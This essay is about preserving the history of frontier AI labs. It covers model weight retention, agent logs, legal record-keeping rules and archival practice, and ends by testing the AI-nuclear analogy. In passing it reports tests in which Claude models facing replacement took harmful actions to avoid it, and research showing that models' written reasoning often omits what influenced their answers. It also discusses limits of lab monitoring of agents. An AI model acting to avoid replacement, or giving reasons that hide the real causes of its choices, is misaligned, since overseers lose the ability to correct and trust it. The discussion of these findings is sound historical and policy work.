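When a company retires a hosted model, outsiders immediately lose access to it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice before withdrawing Codex, an early model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it, and OpenAI then let researchers apply for continued access. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024.

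In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom recalls that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and quickly restored it after a public outcry. (OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.) Haggstrom had little sympathy for users' attachment to the model, but he accepts that researchers need old models to measure how fast AI is improving.

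Vale, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, fears that the field is already losing its recent history in this way, and found only one notable discussion of the problem, a comment in Nature Communications by Johnson and Obradovich (2024) titled *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*. They accept that developers may reasonably want to restrict outdated models, but ask developers and policymakers to find retirement methods that respect this interest while preserving the technology and letting scientists compare versions. A company could meet both aims by keeping a complete copy that only approved researchers can use.

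### Promises to keep the weights

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, the possibility that models have welfare of their own, and tests in which Claude models facing replacement had taken harmful actions to avoid it.

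The internal-use clause should preserve some models that are never released to the public. But it does not cover a finished model that nobody used, or the copies that a lab saves partway through training. It may also leave out the unreleased Claude of 2022, unless the version that Anthropic launched in March 2023 had the same weights. The promise mentions only weights, though a company that wanted to run a model again would presumably keep the tokenizer and code too. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and a buyer or a bankruptcy court might decide not to keep the files.

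Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript. In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's replies about its retirement were mostly neutral and included a request to standardise the interviews, which Anthropic did. Historians should treat these transcripts as evidence of what Anthropic asked and how the model responded under those conditions, not as testimony about how Anthropic built the model. The company warns that the interview's context can bias the answers.

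The first model to go through the whole process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still reach it through the Claude website, and others can apply to use it through Anthropic's API. Anthropic kept it available partly because many users and staff were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for later models. If other companies follow this example, the old models that stay easiest to study will be the popular ones, not necessarily the ones that mattered most.

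When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive to give to historians in the future. His post covered only that model and gave no date for the gift. Elon Musk's xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models, and Musk said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Google publishes the dates when customers will lose access to its hosted Gemini models, but those dates don't show what happens to the weights. Models with downloadable weights, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are safer from loss because anyone can keep a copy.

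Storing a model costs far less than keeping it available. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which a cloud company will store for a few hundred dollars a year. Keeping the model ready to answer questions at any moment takes about 16 H100 chips, which cost about $280,000 a year at $2 an hour each. Anthropic gives a similar reason for retiring models, writing that the cost of access grows roughly in line with the number it serves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* that keeping every model fully available would be impractical, but thinks compromises are worth considering. One would be to load an old model only when a researcher books it. A week on those 16 chips would cost about $5,400.

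Haggstrom's main objection is that a lab might discover, months after a release, that a model can help people build biological weapons. He argues that the lab might then have to destroy the weights, because a thief could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out, and that Anthropic should therefore not have made its promise. One of his readers suggested keeping such a model offline in a secure building, with a date for deletion, which would address much of the worry about theft. The risk from a model's hacking ability should also shrink as defences improve, so a long delay may be better than destruction. Delay helps less with knowledge of biological weapons, which could remain dangerous for decades.

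### Proving that the file still exists

Outsiders can't easily check that a company has kept a secret file. Cryptographers have a partial solution, called proof of retrievability. When a lab archives a model, it divides the file into blocks, adds some redundant data so that it can repair small losses, and publishes a short fingerprint of the whole. Every few months, a public random number selects some of the blocks. The lab then posts the result of a calculation that it could do only if it still had those blocks. Anyone can check the result against the fingerprint, and a suitable scheme reveals nothing about the weights.

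If the lab has lost a fraction f of the blocks and the test selects n of them, the chance that the test misses the loss is about

(1 − f)^n

With 1% of the blocks missing and 460 selected, that chance is about 1%.

The proof shows only that the lab still has the file it registered. A lab could register a file of zeros, keep it, and still produce a valid proof. To rule this out, an independent auditor would have to run the archived copy when the lab registers it and compare its answers with those of the public product. The proof also doesn't show that the lab has kept the inference code or the old system prompts, or that it will ever let a historian use the model. It can't help with a model that the lab deleted without registering.

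### How the AlexNet code came back

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image-recognition network, at the University of Toronto. Its wide margin of victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest led much of the field to take up neural networks. Programs called AlexNet were easy to find online, but many were reconstructions from the published paper.

In 2020 Hansen Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum, asked Krizhevsky about releasing the original source code. Google owned it because it had bought the three men's company in 2013. Hinton, who then worked at Google, put Hsu in touch with the right people there. They spent five years negotiating the release and helped the museum work out which of several versions to publish. The museum released the code in March 2025.

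AlexNet was an easy case. Its inventors were alive and willing to help, its owner had little commercial reason left to keep the code secret, and Krizhevsky had trained the network on two graphics cards. Hundreds of people write the code for a current frontier model, and it may refer to internal systems that the company has since shut down. Somebody should record which version of the code was actually used while the engineers still remember.

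### How much of the work agents do

| Lab | Measure | Date in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's share of code contributions | September | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | August | 26% |
| Anthropic | Agent hours per employee hour | August | 6 |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday in research | Mid-August | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | October | 46% |

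The first figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, which also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* had reported similar claims in mid-2026 and warned that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Agents can produce code in bulk, so the volume of code is a poor measure of its value.

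The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded each task on Epoch AI's automation scale. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached the top grade, full autonomy. The starting point is less clear, since IT之家 gives under 1% in February and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives 1% in March.

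*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio of six agent hours to one, which counts only agents in interactive use. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a ratio for the company's research organisation that includes most of the agents used there. The two ratios therefore don't allow a fair comparison between the companies.

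OpenAI published its success rate in November, in *The jagged frontier*, the next instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026). The rate is an average, and results differed widely between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported for TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving writing inference code. For the September edition, OpenAI had used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes.

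Models therefore helped to produce several of these statistics about models. To check them, a historian would need the sampled tasks, the graders' instructions and the grading model's weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluation group had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also thought that much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation. It did publish a table of what it could and could not discuss, which gives later researchers a list of things to ask for.

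### Choices that nobody saw

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run is going badly. The agent starts several other agents, tries a dozen settings, drops eleven and recommends one, which the researcher accepts. In an interview ten years later, the researcher could explain why they accepted the recommendation, but not why the agents rejected the other settings. Nobody at the company ever knew, so the log is the only record of that choice, and the reasons are lost if the log is.

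With so much agent activity, this probably happens often. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Automatic monitoring screened every action. According to IT之家, a second system flagged about 100,000 conversations a week but passed only the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Employees look at their own agents' work, but Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading all of it would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

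People still make the larger choices, according to OpenAI, which found that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The logs should preserve these interventions word for word, which makes them good evidence of what researchers cared about at the time.

Agents are also changing the records that people leave. At OpenAI, researchers are posting fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Questions that colleagues once answered in public now go to an agent, so a historian who has only the chat archive might think the problems had gone away. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a passage saying that unlogged meetings and direct messages at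 Anthropic have become "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". If staff respond by writing more down where agents can find it, historians will benefit. But the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and those discussions will survive only if somebody records them.

### Why an agent's reasons need checking

An agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of a choice, even though it looks like the explanatory memo that historians hope to find. The text can influence what the model does next, but it omits much of the computation that produced each word.

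In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may disclose more or less than these did. The people who told Axios about "cover stories" were describing something worse than omission.

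A historian with the log, the weights and the files the agent was using could run a better test by restarting the task just before the choice, removing a suspected cause, such as a message about a deadline, and repeating the run a few hundred times. If the agent chose differently much more often without the message, the message probably mattered, whatever reasons the agent originally gave. Historians have never been able to do this with a human manager. METR's website lists an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack, so some outside study of agents' conduct has begun.

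### What keeping the logs would cost

The text of agent logs is cheap to store. If each of Anthropic's billion decisions in August left 10 kilobytes of text (roughly 1,600 words), the month's logs would fill 10 terabytes and cost about $200 a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Ten times that volume would cost about $2,000 a month, well below the $23,000 that Udinmwen reports some researchers' agents using in a day. Copies of the code and files that agents worked on would take up much more space, but nobody could rerun a decision without them.

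The other costs are harder to estimate. Logs may contain passwords, unreleased research and employees' private messages, so a company has to guard them. It may also have to hand them over in a lawsuit. Its lawyers may well recommend deleting them unless the law requires the company to keep them.

People may also be too ready to throw away machine-written records. *Value attributed to text-based archives generated by artificial intelligence*, published in 2023, reports an experiment in which participants gave lower ratings to archives they believed an AI had written and were more likely to destroy them. The effect was fairly small, and the participants were not deciding whether to keep a lab's files. Still, an engineer clearing old storage may see machine-written text as clutter.

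To make the material manageable, Cohen suggests building on Claude Science, Anthropic's research software, which already saves results with the code, a plain description of the work and the conversation that produced them. He proposes adding an agent called The Librarian, which would summarise a scholar's dealings with AI in a readable text file for the university's archive. A lab could archive a similar summary of each project. Because these summaries would themselves be a model's account of what happened, they should cite the original logs, which someone should keep.

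If a lab will not keep everything, it could save all the logs from its main training runs and serious incidents, plus a random sample of the rest. If it kept only the logs its monitors flagged, historians would have a detailed record of misbehaviour but almost nothing about ordinary research.

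## What companies, governments and archives are keeping now

A lab can decide whether to keep most of its logs, chats and old models. Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have slightly limited that choice. They wrote the new rules for inspectors, who normally arrive within a few years, so none requires records to be kept for more than ten years, whereas the codebreaking computer Colossus stayed secret for about thirty.

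### Records the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. A company based elsewhere must also appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on sale. A copy of an American lab's documentation should therefore exist in Europe, though the representative holding it may be the lab's own subsidiary.

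Companies can follow a code of practice that explains the rules in detail, or show in some other way that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had power to enforce the rules since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. It therefore did not sign the transparency chapter, which is the one that covers training. Signatories to that chapter document each model's training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and keep that record for ten years after the model reaches the market, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

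The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the most capable models. Signatories keep a detailed description of each model's architecture, safety evaluations and safeguards for the same ten years. OpenAI left the architecture out of its GPT-4 report, but the architecture of newer models should be in a file that the Commission's AI Office can request.

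Signatories also promise to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments. Historians would want this material most, but the commitment to keep it is the weakest. The ten-year rule comes earlier in the text and does not seem to cover these decisions, and a company may leave the material scattered until the AI Office asks for it.

Two less prominent provisions may be more useful. Companies have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and state their assumptions. This should leave a series of dated forecasts. At least once a year after a model goes on sale, they also have to review their own safety policy and list any cases in which they broke it, with the reasons. For serious incidents, they keep a record of the chain of events and an analysis of the cause for at least five years. The drafters explain that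 such information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of the incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that redacts a document it must publish under the law has to describe the redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and justify any material change to it within 30 days. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. These summaries may be the only official record of some models that never go on sale. The public can't request them, because the legislature exempted them from the state's open-records law.

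New York's RAISE Act originally had stricter rules on records. The 2025 bill would have made developers keep enough detail about their safety tests for an outsider to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with legislators. The 2026 amendments dropped the rule about repeatable tests and replaced most of the act with text modelled on California's. The amended version takes effect in January 2027.

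Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it has to file audited accounts, quarterly reports and its most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which puts them online. The commission also publishes its staff's letters questioning a company's filings, along with the replies, and these can show what the company first tried to leave out. Because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, anyone who buys a share can ask to inspect recent board minutes for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected misconduct. Writing a history probably wouldn't qualify, and the company can insist on confidentiality.

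| Rule | What somebody must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, held by a non-EU developer's representative | 10 years from sale |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation, architecture, safety evaluations | 10 years from sale |
| EU code of practice | Records of serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical and quality-control documents | 10 years from sale |
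| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least 6 months |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Full text of documents published with redactions | 5 years |
| US securities law | Auditors' working papers | 7 years |

High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Their documentation rule applies only from December 2027 or August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports the six-month minimum for keeping logs. A lab's own research agents would not normally count as high-risk systems, so none of the rules in the table requires the lab to keep the agents' routine logs.

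Most of the European retention periods start on the day a model goes on sale, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. The rules in the table therefore don't require a lab to keep anything from a training run it cancels. Even a lab that put a model on the European market in August 2025 may destroy its documentation in August 2035, when many of the people who built it will still be working. Papers that the AI Office has requested could last longer, since EU institutions open their historical archives after 30 years, with exceptions for commercial secrets.

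### Safety policies and their change logs

Labs also publish safety policies, which set out what they will test for and what would make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve companies with such a policy, and all twelve policies provided for updates. The EU code requires every update to have a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the policy changed.

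Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety targets that the company has met, altered or dropped, shows how much a good change log can preserve. It gives the wording and date of each version. The entries for one security goal, for example, record a delay and doubts that the last entry alone would not show. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to launch some ambitious security projects by 1 April, and listed a small trial of working under extreme security as one candidate. On 2 April it named the trial as a current project, with a first phase due by 15 May. In May it moved that date to 30 September because it wanted the resources for other security work, and by then it had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. In October it judged the goal "broadly achieved", while noting that it had not concentrated on physical security.

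The archive also mentions documents that outsiders can't see. On 29 March 2026 Anthropic finished an internal report on how its data retention policies affected safety, and in May it decided not to set a public goal based on the report. The company wrote that it was already changing its retention practices for some future models. The report concerns customers' data rather than the company's own files, but historians now know its title and date and have a reason to ask about it.

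In these entries, companies are still explaining themselves, and their summaries can be much less informative than the documents they summarise. On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the February 2026 revision of its main safety policy reflects its "current understanding of AI". Critics organised by the Center for AI Safety pointed out that the revision had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Anyone writing about that decision needs to compare the old and new texts.

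One security project in the archive could also help historians. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether output came from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all the text its models produce internally. It did this to catch attackers who tamper with a model. If the company keeps the signatures with its agent logs, a later reader could confirm which model wrote them, which is better provenance than most typed memos have.

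### Evaluators inside the labs

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The EU code is firmer about delay, but only for independent evaluators who test models already on the market. A company can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional need.

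METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much the redactions matter. METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A historian with only the published report would probably have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and would not have known it without METR's remark.

The evaluators' notes may therefore be more valuable than their reports. They could be the only full record of some tests, because Anthropic runs outside evaluations with "zero data retention" where it can, meaning it does not store the questions and answers. Bank examiners' papers are better protected, because they belong to a public agency that has to follow rules about what it may destroy. METR is a private organisation that can lose its funding or close, and a contract might oblige it to return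 or delete what it has seen. An agreement on access should state where the notes go when the work ends.

### The dispute over White House records

Governments also hold part of this history. In the United States, a letter from the Commerce Department to a lab falls under the Federal Records Act. The papers of the president and his immediate staff fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes them public property. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out the 1978 act's terms in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). A president controls his records while in office but must ensure that his decisions are "adequately documented". He may destroy only papers without lasting value, and only after getting the Archivist's written views. Most records become open to requests no later than five years after he leaves office. He can close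 some categories, including trade secrets and confidential advice, for up to twelve years. Those two categories might cover much of what AI companies tell the White House.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole act unconstitutional. The next day the White House counsel, David Warrington, sent staff new guidance saying that they should preserve material related to their duties and could not permanently delete emails. The main exception was text messages, which staff were to keep only if a message was the sole record of a decision or held information not available elsewhere. The sender would have to judge, perhaps within minutes, what would later matter. American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) describes the guidance as making preservation voluntary, which makes it sound more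 lax than it was.

American Oversight, a watchdog group, and the American Historical Association sued on 6 April. Their complaint, *AHA v. Trump As Filed Complaint* (American Historical Association, 2026), accuses the Justice Department of simply deciding that the Supreme Court was wrong in 1977 to uphold a similar law aimed at Richard Nixon's tapes. Bates's summary is fairer to the department, which first argued that the Nixon law was narrower and only then that the court had erred. KTVZ reported that the department also responded to the lawsuit by arguing that historians faced no imminent harm because White House policy was still "consistent" with the act.

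Bates disagreed, and on 20 May he found the act likely constitutional. He saw a substantial risk to records on personal devices, records the president or vice president creates himself, and records the president throws away. His order took effect on 26 May and covers the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). It does not bind the president or vice president. DRG News (2026) reported that staff may not use texts or disappearing messages for official business without copying them to an official account.

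The government appealed on 2 June, and Bates later paused the rest of the case but left the order in force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. At a hearing on 16 October the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's power over his papers would end, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The case could still reach the Supreme Court, according to Johnson (2026), in *Do Americans own the president's papers?*

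The guidance was in effect for nearly eight weeks before the order. Any texts that staff discarded then are probably gone, whatever the courts decide. Those weeks include most of April 2026, the month Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

### Long queues and unwritten agreements

Records that survive can still take decades to open. The US National Archives added 463 terabytes of electronic records to its permanent collection in 2024, according to Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last*. At August 2026 rates, Anthropic's agent logs alone might come to about a quarter of that in a year. Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the archives, told the magazine that freedom of information requests often take years to answer completely, and some take more than a decade. Staff have to find the files and remove anything exempt.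 Old formats add to the work, and a careless conversion can misrepresent the original.

Classified papers take longer still to be released. Most American ones are due for automatic release after 25 years, with many exceptions. Britain normally transfers government records to its National Archives within 20 years. Its AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its files on the models it has tested should be transferred too, unless officials withhold them for security reasons.

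Some agreements may have no written text. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", which is broader and does not mention the military. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written summary of the meeting.

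For now, a historian can write that Bessent announced an agreement, but not that the two governments made one. The best evidence would be notes taken by both sides' interpreters and officials in the room. Those notes are at some risk. In 2019 the Washington Post reported that Trump had taken his interpreter's notes after a meeting with Vladimir Putin in 2017. Without notes, historians would have to compare recollections, as they do for Stalin's reply to Truman at Potsdam.

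### Chinese records

China's Archives Law, revised in 2020, generally opens state archives after 25 years, but it lets officials keep material closed for national security or other major interests. Access is less predictable in practice. The Foreign Ministry began opening its early files in 2004, and historians wrote books from them, but around 2013 it withdrew most of them. Researchers who had made copies then held some of the only accessible evidence. For the same reason, it is safest to save a copy of any open Chinese source on AI on the day it is used.

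Chinese companies are a more promising source than ministries. Alibaba files annual reports with American regulators, and the Hong Kong share sales of MiniMax and Z.ai have already produced figures for their compute spending. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the generative AI services registered with it, including dates and company names. Several Chinese labs also release weights and technical papers, so outsiders can examine DeepSeek's R1 more closely than OpenAI's o1. They can't easily find out why DeepSeek's managers chose to release R1, or what officials told them. Interviews are also hard to get. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff could not travel abroad freely.

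### How archivists choose

Archivists expect to discard most records, and the US National Archives estimates that it permanently keeps only 1–3% of federal ones. In *Appraising the Records of Modern Science and Technology* (1985), Joan Haas, Helen Samuels and Barbara Simmons set out a method for choosing which scientific records to keep. They started from the activities involved in research, such as getting money, planning an experiment and reporting results, and asked which records gave the best evidence of each. This avoids keeping all of a famous person's office files but nothing from the people who ran the equipment.

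Research projects shared by many institutions are also hard to document because they have no permanent home. When one ends, its papers stay with whichever university, laboratory or funding agency held them, and each may assume that another has the important ones. The American Institute of Physics studied this problem through the 1990s, and its historians and archivists interviewed participants in physics experiments, space missions and other large collaborations. The institute recommended keeping a small core of records for every collaboration, such as proposals, agreements and the spokesperson's files, and a much fuller set for a few that experts judged significant. It wanted experts to make that judgement early, while the work was still going on.

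A frontier model comes from one company, but its records are similarly scattered among cloud providers, firms that employ raters, and evaluators. The two-level rule also suits a lab that trains hundreds of models, which could keep a page or two on each model and almost everything on one or two a year.

Between 2003 and 2008 the institute then studied physicists at fifteen large American companies, and found that few of the companies had a working archive for research. Laboratory notebooks survived best, because companies needed them to prove who had invented something first. An AI lab has less reason to keep an equivalent, because American patents have gone to the first person to file since 2013, and labs keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

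DuPont showed that a company can open its files to historians without controlling their conclusions. In the 1980s it supported David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith and gave them access to its research and executive files. *Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988) covers the firm's research from 1902 to 1980, including expensive failures, and remains one of the fullest accounts of how a company decided what to study. The eight-year gap between the end of that period and publication probably eased the concerns of the company's lawyers. Many of DuPont's records are now at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, where other historians can check the work.

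Keeping all records in-house is riskier than giving them to an outside archive. In October 2017 a wildfire in California destroyed more than 100 boxes of papers from Hewlett-Packard's founders, held by Keysight, a successor company. Apple had given its historical collection to Stanford University twenty years earlier.

### A minimum deposit

A lab could apply the same approach by depositing a small core of records with an outside archive every year and keeping each deposit closed for 25 years. The selection below gives priority to records of the decisions described in earlier sections as hardest to recover. It leaves out model weights, which need different storage.

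| Record | What exists by default | What the lab would add |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large training runs, including cancelled ones | Job records for runs that started | Purpose, date, who decided, and why a run stopped or never began |
| Papers on release and risk decisions | Some tracking of key decisions, for signatories of the EU code | Minutes, the memo people read beforehand, written objections |
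| Compute and staff by team | Budgets and payroll | A dated copy each quarter |
| Inventory of training data | A summary in the EU documentation | Sources, filtering rules, and deletions with reasons |
| System cards, risk reports and outside evaluations | Full texts, for a few years | Permanent copies without redactions |
| Incident files | Reports to regulators | The agent logs and reviewers' notes behind them |
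| Guide to code names and organisation charts | Scattered pages on internal sites | One updated list |
| Sealed interviews with staff on both sides of a dispute | Nothing | An hour or two with each person |

The register of training runs deserves priority. It would take only a few hours a month to maintain, no law requires it, and it is the only item that would reliably show what a lab decided not to do. The guide to code names would take even less work, and without it a reader in 2051 may not understand the other records.

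The terms of the deposit matter as much as its contents. Each year's deposit should open on a fixed date without anyone's permission, because in 2051 the company's managers may not want to help, or the company may no longer exist. The lab should also publish a short digital fingerprint of the files on the day it hands them over, so later readers can check that nobody has altered them.

### What companies would object to

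Legal exposure is the strongest objection. A court can override an archive's promise to keep papers closed. Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland, who had understood that their tapes would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 the American government subpoenaed the tapes on behalf of the British police, and the college eventually had to hand some of them over.

Litigants can already obtain the same papers from the company's own files, and most civil claims expire well within 25 years. But a deposit does keep documents that the company could otherwise have lawfully deleted, and some of those might lose it a case. A company facing copyright claims worth billions may refuse to take that risk. It could reduce the risk by leaving out privileged documents, since giving them to an outsider might forfeit the privilege. Legislators could reduce it further by protecting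 deposits from civil discovery for a set period, as long as the company's originals remained discoverable. The EU code sets a modest precedent by stating that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

Security is easier to deal with. The list contains no weights, and the lab can remove test results that explain how to make a weapon. It can also encrypt the deposit and divide the key among several institutions. With a method called secret sharing, any three of five holders can rebuild the key, while two of them together learn nothing about it. The danger is then that too many holders lose their parts. If each has an 80% chance of still having its part after 25 years, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five do is

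10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 94%

With seven holders, any three of whom can open the archive, the chance that it can still be opened rises to 99.5%. Adding holders also makes it easier for three of them to open the archive early, so a lab would have to decide which risk worried it more.

Staff have their own reasons to object. Their work accounts contain medical bills and private quarrels alongside the files a researcher wants, so archives are cautious about opening them. The list avoids most of this problem because it covers meeting papers but not inboxes. It does include the names of people who argued for or against a decision, and they should know in advance that they will be named.

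That knowledge might make them less frank. The best evidence comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings for years, and the committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found that newer members conformed more, but found that these members prepared better too, and thought that the discussion had become more informative on balance. A 25-year delay should weaken both effects, though a 30-year-old researcher might still expect to be working when the files open.

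## Testing an analogy: AI and nuclear weapons

If a lab began depositing its papers next year on the terms just described, the first papers would open in the early 2050s. People who must make decisions about AI before then often reason from older technologies with a fuller public record. When they write about the international control of AI, they turn most often to the atomic bomb.

LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI. They concern what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete, an evolutionary process), how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. Maas lists nuclear weapons among the uses, as a "critical strategic asset", in the same group as electricity. People who think of AI as a product will look to consumer safety law, while those who compare it to a nuclear weapon will worry about races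 between states.

The choice of analogy somewhat affects opinion, though perhaps less than people who argue about metaphors suppose. In a 2011 experiment that LawAI describes, some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read about a beast were keener on law-and-order policies, but a majority of both groups favoured them. Maas thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But people can draw wrong conclusions from an analogy, so a test should examine those conclusions.

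### How to test an analogy

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught American officials to use history, and their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends two simple exercises. One is to separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed. The other is to list the similarities and differences between the present situation and the past event used as an analogy.

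One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. A new strain infected recruits at an American army base and killed one of them, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. They knew the virus had spread at the base, but they presumed that it would spread across the country and be as deadly as in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme that December after some of those vaccinated developed paralysis.

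In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to send combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. Many of them compared Vietnam with Korea. They used the comparison to judge what was at stake (American resolve against communist aggression), what to do (send troops) and whether it would work (South Korea had survived). George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out that South Korea had a more stable government and had faced an open invasion, but his colleagues kept using the comparison. Khong's explanation is largely psychological. People tend to choose a past event that resembles the present on the surface, then fit new information to it and explain away whatever doesn't fit.

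These ideas can be combined into a procedure, with the fifth and sixth steps added to make it harder for a weak analogy to pass:

1. Write the inference as one sentence that somebody could act on. "AI is like nuclear weapons" is too vague to test.
2. Separate what is known, unclear and presumed, for the past event as well as the present one.
3. List the likenesses and differences, and mark the ones that could change the outcome.
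4. Note what people are using the comparison to judge: the stakes, the options or the chances of success. It may be sound for one and misleading for another.
5. Name the causal link, meaning whatever produced the result then and would have to produce it again.
6. State what observation would count against the inference, before looking for it.

The last step is similar to what Neustadt and May call "Alexander's question". They named it after a doctor who asked the other vaccine advisers in 1976 what evidence would change their minds.

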